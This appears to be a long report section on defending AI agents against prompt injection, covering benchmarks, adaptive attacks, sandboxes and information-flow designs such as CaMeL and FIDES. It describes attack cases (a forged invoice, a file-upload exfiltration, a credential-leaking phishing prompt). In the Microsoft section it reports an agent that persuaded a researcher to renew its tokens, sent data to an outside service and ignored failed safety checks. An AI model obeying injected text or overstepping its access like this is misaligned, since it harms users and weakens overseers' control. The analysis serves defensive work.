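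These rates apply to attacks that people wrote before the test, often against other models, but a real attacker can write a new one. The score also depends on which attacks the benchmark includes. In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 2.0% after fifteen attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In September, after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the same model scored 4.8%. The testers had also changed how they ran Anthropic's other safeguards, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

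Adding attacks of the same type does not help much. The most obvious test is to plant a command unrelated to the user's task, such as an order to print a particular word. Gong and colleagues suspected that models learn to reject whatever looks out of place but might still accept a small change to an otherwise correct answer. In their example, a user asks for an announcement of a workshop at 10 a.m., and the attacker tries to change the time to 11 a.m. The forged bank details work the same way, since the user does want the assistant to pay the printing firm.

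Gong and colleagues built such near-target attacks for ten sets of language tasks and two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and tried them on seven models. They allowed three attempts per task and did not adapt the attacks to any model. Near-target attacks succeeded more often than standard ones against every model. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained specifically to resist prompt injection, standard attacks succeeded on 3.2% of language tasks. Attacks that aimed for a plausible wrong answer succeeded on 36.7%, so much of the apparent resistance to injection was resistance to irrelevant commands.

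Large collections of attacks can also be less varied than their size suggests. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a bigger collection may be one attack repeated many times. Training on many versions of the same attack mostly teaches the model to recognise that attack.

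The best models now score too well on many older tests for the results to be informative. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models already scored near the maximum on the commonly used ones. OpenAI therefore trained an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* says that it is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to advertise them, but if the claim is right, the model had a perfect score on every other known benchmark and was still vulnerable.

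### Attackers that adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew how they worked. The defences, which included special prompts, training and classifiers, were meant to stop prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to talk a model out of its rules). Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with automated searches that used the result of each attempt to improve the next. They also held a competition for human attackers. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

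Those conditions favoured the attacker. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually cannot see why an attempt failed, and may not get thousands more attempts. The study also tested research prototypes, often one at a time, while companies combine several defences and update them. Its result is most convincing as a criticism of how researchers had measured success. Wang and colleagues found the same problem across the field. Of 37 papers on attacks, 14 used automated searches, but researchers still tested defences mainly against hand-written text.

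Anthropic now publishes adaptive tests of its own models. The tests below use Shade, an attacking system from Gray Swan that learns from repeated attempts. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against older Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with each model's extended reasoning on.

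| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same scenarios, and the main difference was a stronger attacker. Even with probes in place, that attacker found at least one working attack against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because the attacker had practised on the exact scenarios, and real attackers rarely know their target so well. The percentages are better evidence that working attacks exist than of how often criminals will find them.

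The probes removed about 80% of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only 19% of those on Sonnet 5. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and auto mode's reviewer independently. If two layers each missed 10% of attacks at random, only 1% would get past both. The Sonnet 5 result suggests that different layers can miss the same attacks. One explanation is that text subtle enough to fool a resistant model is also more likely to fool the probes.

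Guardrails can also interfere with each other. In the stronger test, a classifier that guards against misuse for hacking sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, so the weaker component determined how secure the whole system was, as in a program that mixes Rust and C. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. But the classifier chose which requests each model answered, so the two groups may not have been equally dangerous, and Fable 5.1 might do worse if it answered every request.

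Results vary just as much with the type of task. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding test in February 2026, but when it controlled a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised that to 78.6%. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. By September, coding had become the weak point, while Shade succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1's control of a computer. A single attack success rate for a product doesn't show these differences, and a better attacker can change which task is most exposed.

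Auto mode has the best published result in the browser. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 web scenarios with ten attempts each and recorded no successful attacks, whereas 2.64% of attempts succeeded without safeguards. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, zero failures in 110 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. Testers also first developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result does not measure how well auto mode would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

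## Containing an agent with sandboxes and network limits

Every guardrail lets some attacks through, so the damage also depends on what a hijacked agent can reach. Anthropic splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do. The company says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while wider access keeps increasing the potential harm. If a guardrail lets through a tenth as many attacks but the agent gains access to ten times as much of value, the expected loss stays the same. Containment limits the harm by restricting which files, network connections and credentials the agent can use, and the restrictions apply whatever the model outputs.

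### How the limits work

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a project downloaded from the internet. The project's notes contain an attacker's hidden instruction to read the programmer's cloud credentials from another folder and send them to the attacker's server.

A process sandbox can block the first step, opening the credentials file. A program can open files only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. The sandbox gives the kernel rules for one program and everything that program starts, and the kernel blocks access to the credentials file. macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt, and Linux users can install one called bubblewrap. Both are lightweight and start quickly, but the confined program still shares a kernel with the rest of the machine, so a memory bug in the kernel could let an attacker escape the sandbox.

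A virtual machine runs its own kernel on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. An attacker who takes over that kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the real computer. The real computer's files are not available inside the virtual machine unless someone mounts the folder that holds them. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete. The software has to follow any shortcuts before it checks a path, because a shortcut inside an approved folder can point to a file outside it.

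Network limits block the second step. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, so every connection goes through a proxy, a program that allows connections only to approved addresses. If the attacker's server is not one of them, the credentials stay on the machine.

Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is safer still, because a hijacked agent then cannot leak them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code sends finished work to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that the agent is changing only the agreed branch of the project, then attaches the access token.

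### Three products, three designs

Anthropic uses a different form of containment in each of its three main agent products. When Claude writes code in the chat service claude.ai, the code runs in a container on Anthropic's servers. The container uses gVisor, which handles most of a program's requests itself instead of passing them to the server's kernel. Because nothing runs on the user's computer, the containment is mainly meant to protect Anthropic's servers and isolate customers from one another. The drawbacks are that Claude's workspace lasts for only one session and that Claude cannot open the user's files.

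Claude Code would be of little use under those limits, because programmers want it to work on their own files with their own tools. At launch, Claude could read freely but had to ask before writing, running a command or using the network. Users soon approved about 93% of requests, often with little attention, so Anthropic added a process sandbox that lets Claude write inside the project and denies network access by default. Anthropic could still rely on users to judge the remaining requests, since most users are programmers who can read a shell command.

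Most Cowork users cannot judge whether an agent's action is safe to approve, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. It put Cowork in a full virtual machine that could access only the folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine receives a limited token for each session. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms work from outside the virtual machine's kernel and would keep working even if an attacker took complete control of that kernel.

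In Cowork's first version, even the agent loop (the software that calls the model and carries out its tool calls) ran inside the virtual machine. Nothing outside the machine had the authority to grant an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, all of Cowork stopped working, and Claude could not help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop outside the virtual machine and left code execution inside.

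It also moved the local MCP servers, small programs that connect an agent to other software through the shared Model Context Protocol standard, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and some had to connect to a database on the user's computer anyway.

Anthropic says moving the loop had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still confines any code the agent runs. That seems right, as long as the loop has no serious bugs. Moving the MCP servers weakened security more, since they now run like any other program the user installs, and administrators have to decide which ones to allow. The reasons for both moves were reliability and compatibility rather than computing overhead, much as compatibility mattered more than speed for several of the Windows protections.

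Corporate customers complained instead that the software their security teams use to monitor employees' computers could not track activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company with strict monitoring rules could therefore reject the more isolated product.

### What failed and what held

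Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that worked before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, an attacker could add a settings file to a project with a command for Claude Code to run automatically. Claude Code read project settings at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so a programmer who opened the project just to review it would run the attacker's command. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ignore project settings until the user accepts. Training the model would not have prevented this failure, because the model played no part in it.

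Cowork's network limits failed in a subtler way, through an address they were meant to allow. Cowork needs Anthropic's own service, api.anthropic.com, to work, so that address was on the approved list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

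Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine that rejects any request to the service without that session's own token. The company now treats approving an address as permission to use everything it offers, including uploads.

The third case is the February phishing exercise, in which Claude gave away a colleague's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. There was no bug to fix, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing connections could have stopped it. When the team posted the working prompt in the company's Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team then added a unique string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

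Anthropic concludes that the parts a company builds itself are usually the weakest. Its hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux filter that limits which system calls a program can make) all worked, but the proxy it built itself failed. Developers of the established tools have had years to fix the flaws that attackers found. Anthropic's conclusion fits the startup bug and the upload, but in the phishing exercise the boundary was missing rather than badly built. A handful of incidents at one company is also weak evidence of how often hypervisors fail in general.

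The hardest parts of containment already exist, which makes the forecast for its adoption mildly encouraging. Rust and CHERI, by contrast, took years of research before anyone could ship them. The remaining work is to decide which files and network addresses each agent needs, and to write the connecting code without mistakes.

### Microsoft's repair agent

Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in a company's cloud systems and can fix them. In August 2026, after a year of running it, Microsoft described how the agent's own mistakes, made without any attacker's involvement, had led the company to rebuild it. During an early test, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read the source code of its own control software, worked out the login procedure, persuaded a researcher to complete it and saved the new tokens for later. Another time, it had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it uploaded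 the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.

Both mistakes were possible because the control software, tools, credentials and model-written code all shared one machine. Microsoft separated them, so the reasoning and control software now run in a trusted environment, while tools and model-written code run in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. Each agent has its own microVM, and a boundary outside it blocks outgoing connections unless Microsoft's rules allow them. Microsoft preferred microVMs to containers because containers share the host's kernel.

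Tools inside the microVM still need to log in to other services. Microsoft gives them a placeholder instead of a credential, and a proxy outside swaps it for the real one. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A placeholder for one GitHub project doesn't work for another, so it grants much narrower access than approving an address does. An attacker might still use their own key, as in the Cowork upload, unless the proxy also rejects credentials it did not issue.

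Placeholders don't help with secrets that turn up in ordinary data. The agent once found a password in a customer's code, repeated it in its report and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it, but the filter can remove only those it recognises.

Microsoft and Anthropic ended up with nearly the same layout, in which the agent loop runs outside a virtual machine and code runs inside it. Microsoft started with everything outside and moved code execution in, while Anthropic started with everything inside and moved the agent loop out. Willison (2026) released prototype tools with a similar division in *External sandboxes for coding agents*. They send every command from Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or an agent called Pi to a separate sandbox. If the industry is settling on one design, later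 products should be able to adopt it faster.

Customers may not get a good design by default. Microsoft's documentation from June 2026 listed unrestricted network access as the default for Azure SRE Agent, although Microsoft recommended that setting only for short-term testing without sensitive data. Microsoft may have changed the default before the August article.

### What ships switched on

By October 2026, four widely used coding agents had a built-in sandbox for work on the user's own computer, but *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that two of the four left it off by default. The table also includes Cowork and the code editor Zed.

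| Product | Sandbox on by default | Network access from the sandbox | Notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Yes | Off | Users can approve commands outside it |
| Cursor | Yes, in the recommended mode | Common sites for code and packages | A classifier can approve commands outside it |
| Claude Code | No | No approved addresses at first | File and web tools run outside it |
| GitHub Copilot | No | Adjustable | Weaker network limits on Windows |
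| Claude Cowork | Yes, a virtual machine | Approved addresses | Local MCP servers run outside it |
| Zed | Yes, for terminal and fetch tools | Off | Covers only those tools |

Copilot's local sandbox is the newest of the four. GitHub (2026) released a preview in June that users had to enable in each session, and the finished version on 7 October. Anthropic's documentation already listed Claude Code's sandbox as an option in October 2025, but Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* still described it as off by default in December 2026.

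The companies' stated priorities don't predict these defaults. Anthropic advises developers to design containment first and then steer the model's behaviour, but leaves Claude Code's sandbox off by default. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) calls training and alignment the foundation and the sandbox an addition, yet Codex has the strictest default of the four. Anthropic may not want to disrupt existing users' habits, the same concern that kept Microsoft from turning on SEHOP in Windows Vista.

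Claude Code's sandbox would have given only partial protection against the phishing attack. By default, a sandboxed command can still read most files on the computer, including the cloud credentials that the attack targeted. Sending them out would require connecting to an address that is not on the approved list, so Claude Code would first ask the user for permission or, in auto mode, have a classifier decide. A user who had just pasted in the attacker's prompt might well approve the connection.

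Exceptions like this make isolation depend partly on guardrails. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again outside, and Anthropic's documentation says that in auto mode a classifier decides whether to allow it. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a similar arrangement in the mode that Cursor has recommended by default since May 2026. The kernel enforces the sandbox's rules, but a model decides when they apply, so an attacker can try to fool the model instead of breaking the sandbox. Administrators can forbid such retries in Claude Code and can make it refuse to start when the sandbox is unavailable. Without that second setting, it runs commands unsandboxed whenever the sandbox is unavailable, which is always the case on Windows unless the user installs a Linux environment.

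Cursor's built-in list of approved addresses includes github.com and every address under googleapis.com, because programmers need them constantly. But both can receive files into an account that an attacker controls, which is how data left Cowork.

Agents that run in the cloud avoid many of these problems because the vendor controls the machine and does not have to work around the user's existing setup. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says the cloud version of Codex removes stored secrets before the agent starts work, then runs offline unless the user enables internet access. Cursor gives each cloud agent its own virtual machine, and reported in February 2026 that these agents wrote more than 30% of the code changes it merged into its own products. If more work moves to the cloud, containment could become normal faster than the settings on users' own computers suggest. Nobody has published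 the share of agent sessions that run in a sandbox, so a count of default settings is only a rough guide to how many users are protected.

### Access the agent is meant to have

Containment cannot prevent an agent from misusing the access it needs for its job. A hijacked Cowork can still damage the files in the folder the user chose. It can also leave a malicious instruction in one of those files, where the agent may read it in every later session.

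Microsoft had told Azure SRE Agent to shut down unused virtual machines after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one in which shutting down had been safe. It stole no credentials and contacted no forbidden address. Microsoft now requires a person to approve every change and blocks deletions entirely. The company finds this too blunt because it treats restarting a test machine like restarting a critical one, so it is building a separate guard to judge the risk of each action. Microsoft calls this guard the least settled part of its design, and it is also a guardrail, since it estimates risk and can be wrong.

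The assistant that pays the printing firm has the same problem. A sandbox could protect the rest of the user's computer, and a proxy could keep the bank password away from the model. But the assistant needs to reach the bank to make payments, so the bank's address has to be on the approved list, and the proxy would attach the password whether the payment was going to the printing firm or to the attacker.

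Narrower permissions would help. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, suggests letting an email agent write only to approved recipients, but warns that such limits can make agents less useful. Without a list of approved accounts, the software could block the forged payment only by tracking which email the account number came from, which a sandbox does not do.

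## Keeping untrusted text away from an agent's decisions

Data-flow isolation records where each piece of data came from, such as the account number in the invoice example, and uses ordinary code to decide which text may influence which action.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text, such as emails. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores each piece of untrusted text under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name.

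Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the real text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller display $VAR2. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but the instruction never reaches a model that could act on it.

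Willison let the privileged model read the quarantined model's answer only if the controller could check that the answer belonged to a fixed set, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice".

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that passes raw text to the privileged model removes the protection. The design treats everything the user types as trusted, so it would not have stopped the phishing exercise at Anthropic, in which an employee pasted in the attacker's prompt.

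In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found another flaw. In the invoice example, the privileged model would order a payment to the account number in $VAR2, which the quarantined model extracted from the emails. If an attacker's email causes the quarantined model to extract a forged number, the payment goes to the attacker even though the privileged model never read the attacker's text.

### The invoice in CaMeL

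The DeepMind researchers built CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to close this gap. It keeps the two models but replaces the controller with an interpreter, which runs a program step by step and can apply extra rules to each step. As Willison explains, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For "Summarise my unread email, and pay the invoice from the printing firm", the program might look like this:

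```
emails  = get_unread_emails()
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these emails", emails)
invoice = ask_quarantined("Find the printing firm's invoice", emails,
                          fields=[account_number, amount])
pay(invoice.account_number, invoice.amount)
show_user(summary)
```

The privileged model writes all of this before anything opens the inbox, so the emails cannot affect which steps the program contains.

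The interpreter runs the first step and receives the three emails, including the forged notice. It attaches tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, to the emails. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tag. One records where a value came from, and the other records who may read it.

Next, the quarantined model reads the emails. Suppose the attacker's text fools it, so that it leaves the forged notice out of the summary and returns the attacker's account number with the correct amount of $1,200. The model can do nothing else, because it has no tools and the interpreter accepts only an account number and an amount for the invoice. Both values came from the emails, so the interpreter gives them the emails' tags.

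Before it makes the payment, the interpreter runs the policy for the payment tool. A policy is a short Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their tags, and either allows or denies the call. A sensible policy would allow payments only to accounts the user has typed in or already approved. The attacker's account number came from an email and is not on the approved list, so the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the user, who will still lose the money if they approve it without checking.

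The tags allow a more flexible policy than the approved list alone. In the program above, the quarantined model read all three emails together, so the interpreter must treat each of them as a possible influence on the account number. If the program had first selected only emails from the printing firm's address, the tag would list the firm as the sole source. A policy could then let the firm change its own bank details without the user's approval. That would work only if the mail system verified the sender and the attacker had not broken into the firm's mailbox.

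CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call. CaMeLoT, the extension Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks the program before any tool runs. It uses a model checker, software that examines every path a program could take. In the invoice example, it could detect that the payment relies on an account number from the quarantined model and have the privileged model write a safer plan. The model checker only approximates loops, so it rejects some safe programs.

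### Labels that spread

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses its next step after each result. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

When software combines data, the result takes the stricter label. If *z* is made from *x* and *y*, then *z* is untrusted if either *x* or *y* is, and

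readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

so only people who may read both sources may read the result.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not yet authorised to see them, has emailed Alex to ask about them. Once the assistant has read both emails, its reply can go only to people who were allowed to read both, which is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software will not send it to Marco automatically. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the software could send the reply.

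The same rule applies to the model's output. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a long input shaped a model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of the whole input. A single untrusted email therefore makes every later tool call untrusted. With labels alone, an assistant that had read the inbox could no longer make a payment if the policy required trusted input.

To avoid this, FIDES uses named variables, as the two-model pattern does. It hides a tool's result in a variable only if reading the result would make the label on the model's input stricter. The model can pass the variable to another tool, have a quarantined model process it, or read its contents and accept the stricter label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) identifies this choice as the main difference from CaMeL, whose plan cannot change in response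 to what the tools return.

FIDES also lets the main model learn a limited amount about a text without reading it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The quarantined model first answers only yes or no, and the main model reads that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and names into another variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the main model reading it. An attacker can still cause or prevent a calendar entry, but has only one bit of influence over the main model's decision. That influence grows with the number of questions, since ten yes-or-no questions about one email allow up to 2^10, or 1,024, combinations of answers.

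Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to it. The second, a confidentiality policy, lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. It does not prevent hijacking by itself, but it limits what a hijacked agent can leak.

FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. In these tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent built on GPT-4o, compared with 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off and none with them on. Adding labels and policies to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, so the policies provided the security. Hiding text in variables mainly let the agent complete more tasks under those policies.

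The zero depends on the researchers' labels, which marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The test therefore shows that FIDES enforces its policies when the labels are right, but not that a developer could predict which fields an attacker will use.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states CaMeL's guarantee precisely. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. Suppose the program pays invoices under $2,000 and asks the user about larger ones. An attacker who controls the extracted amount can choose between those outcomes, but cannot make the program forward the inbox to a stranger, because no branch does that. FIDES instead guarantees that any tool call that violates its policy is stopped unless the user approves it.

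These guarantees depend on the user's request being genuine, the tools and enforcing code working correctly, and the labels and policies being right. The designs also trust the model that plans the task, although Costa and colleagues note that models misinterpret requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted.

Accurate labeling is probably the weakest of these assumptions. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, expect deployments to fail where someone has to decide what counts as trusted. For example, GitHub's server for connecting agents labels files and issues from private repositories as trusted. If an employee copies an outsider's bug report into one, any instructions hidden in the report are labeled trusted too.

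A policy can also permit more than its author intended. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that reads public bug reports and can post comments. The introduction says FIDES will block comments while any untrusted text is in the agent's input. In the worked example, however, it blocks a comment because the agent has read private data. A rule about private data would stop a hijacked agent from publishing a password, but not from publishing an attacker's false claim with no private data in it.

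Even with correct labels and policies, an attacker can falsify what the quarantined model extracts. The user with the invoice may keep the $1,200 and still read a summary that leaves out the forged notice. CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks that only change text. An attacker could also inflate the amount while leaving the account number alone, and a policy that checked only the account would let the printing firm receive $12,000. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample policies requires both the recipient and the amount to be untainted, but the assistant would then need an exception to pay any invoice straight from an email.

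An agent's actions can also leak information, even when the agent never sends the data itself. If an agent opens a public web page only when the user's bank balance is above $10,000, the page's owner learns something about the balance from the visit. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES has a property called explicit secrecy, but this property does not cover such leaks. They considered a stronger property but found it too restrictive, because it would essentially bar an agent from any publicly visible action after it had read something private. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two leaks of this general kind in CaMeL itself, one of which used an error that the attacker triggered on purpose.

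### When the next step depends on the text

An agent cannot plan some tasks before it reads anything. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether one sequence of tool calls would work regardless of what the tools returned. No such sequence existed for 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, compared with 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the office tasks.

A branch or a yes-or-no question can handle some of these, such as the meeting request, but not "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", because an item on the list might require any tool the agent has. Several of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked most of them as intended. The software cannot distinguish a file containing instructions to pay a bill from a prompt injection.

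The usual solution is to ask the user. In a later version of FIDES, the user can vouch for a whole document instead of approving each action that follows from it. That brings back the problem of users who approve everything, and vouching for a document that contains a hidden instruction removes the protection. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem for these designs, and say nobody has a principled account of which such tasks can be made secure.

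Better engineering can reduce mistakes in labels and policies, but it cannot remove the conflict between following a document's instructions and ignoring them. Data-flow isolation will therefore probably suit agents with predictable jobs before it suits a general assistant.

### Separate agents for reading and acting

A simpler design uses one agent to read and another to act. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tried this on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. The reader agent opens emails and writes a summary but cannot send anything. The actor agent can send email but receives only the summary. In the full design, the summary is a JSON message with named fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items.

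The attacks came from a public Microsoft challenge in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 different attacks that had succeeded in the challenge and ran them against a single agent built on GPT-5 mini. Of these, 649 (2.83%) succeeded again. Cheng and Tsao then tested the defences on those 649.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
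|---|---|---|
| Structured messages alone, with one agent | 92 | 14.18% |
| Separate agents alone | 2 | 0.31% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

Separation clearly accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. The difference between two successes and none is too small to show that structured messages added any further protection. With no successes in 649 attempts, the true success rate for attacks like these could still be as high as 0.46%, at 95% confidence.

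The choice of attacks probably makes all three defences look more effective than they are. Cheng and Tsao kept only attacks that had beaten the undefended agent, so its attack success rate was necessarily 100%. Because a model's output can vary between runs, some of those attacks might have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. The test also used only one model, and nobody adapted the attacks to the new design.

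A more serious limitation is that 63.7% of the summaries in the full design still contained injected content. The researchers had a filter that could flag suspicious summaries, but they let every summary through to measure this. The actor, a language model with access to tools, read those summaries, although Willison's two-model pattern forbids this. Code guarantees that the reader cannot send email, but the defence against an instruction that survives in the summary is a guardrail, because it depends only on the actor's judgement.

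The assistant was also asked only to summarise emails or answer questions about them. To pay the printing firm, the actor would have to take the account number from the summary, and this design does not record which email the number came from. Separation would prevent the forged notice from triggering the payment tool directly, but the notice could still supply the wrong account number.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a related gap in systems where one CaMeL agent hands work to another. They protected a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent individually. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. The database contained an attacker's instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

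The database agent and the coordinator both ran their programs as planned, and neither of their privileged models read the attacker's instruction. But the coordinator put the summary into a written request to the notification agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the instruction there and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the attacker.

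The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies for this test. A fixed list of approved addresses would have helped, but a policy based on where the address came from probably would not have, because the notification agent received the address in a trusted request. Programs that mix C and Rust have a similar gap.

The proposed fix sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, so the next privileged model reads only the instructions. Running CaMeL on each agent separately did not preserve its guarantee for the whole system, but it still cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% on a benchmark the researchers built for groups of agents. With the fix, the rate was 0.0%.

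### Attackers who know the design

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested most of these designs only against fixed sets of attacks, the kind of testing that made many guardrails look much stronger than they were. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against rules written and updated by a language model. The attack was meant to persuade that model that a malicious action was a routine part of the task.

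Against an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence that Progent can withstand adaptive attackers, because the researchers used a single attack template and suspect that making the instruction sound routine also made the agent less likely to follow it. They work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, but they describe the result as preliminary.

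CaMeL's design is a better reason than this experiment to expect it to hold up. The privileged model writes the program before the email is opened, so the email can't add a step to it, however much an attacker improves the text. The attacker has to target the extracted values, mistakes in labels and policies, or the user who approves exceptions. A good adaptive test would attack all of these, and the result would depend heavily on how a particular company had set up its product.

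### What has shipped

In May 2026, no mainstream agent harness (the software that runs an agent's loop and connects it to tools) used CaMeL or the two-model pattern. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a review for the security company Sophos, McKerchar named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI among the harnesses that used neither. He also found no production-ready implementation of CaMeL and advised companies to rely on containment in the meantime.

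On 20 May, Microsoft announced that it had added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers who build their own agents. The release includes labels, policies, hidden variables and a quarantined model. It is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. They also have to label their data sources, because the output of an unlabelled tool is treated as trusted and public by default. Microsoft asked developers whether it should reverse that default, which would make forgetting a label less risky but block more legitimate actions.

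By mid-June, Microsoft and GitHub had also added FIDES to one mainstream coding agent, GitHub Copilot CLI, which runs in a terminal. It was available through an experimental setting, enforced policies for selected tools from GitHub's own server, and did not yet support other companies' servers. GitHub's server supplied labels only to users who requested them. Microsoft also released an open-source gateway that can label data from servers that don't supply labels, and said it would propose a common label format to the community behind the Model Context Protocol. A shared format would matter for adoption because an agent can enforce rules about a tool's data only if that data is labeled.

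Google has adopted part of the idea in Chrome. Its browsing agent has a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks proposed actions and can veto them. Google says the two-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired it. According to Google Cloud, the critic examines only metadata about an action, so a web page's text cannot manipulate it directly. But the critic is still a guardrail, and it could miss the forged invoice if the metadata did not show that the account number was wrong.

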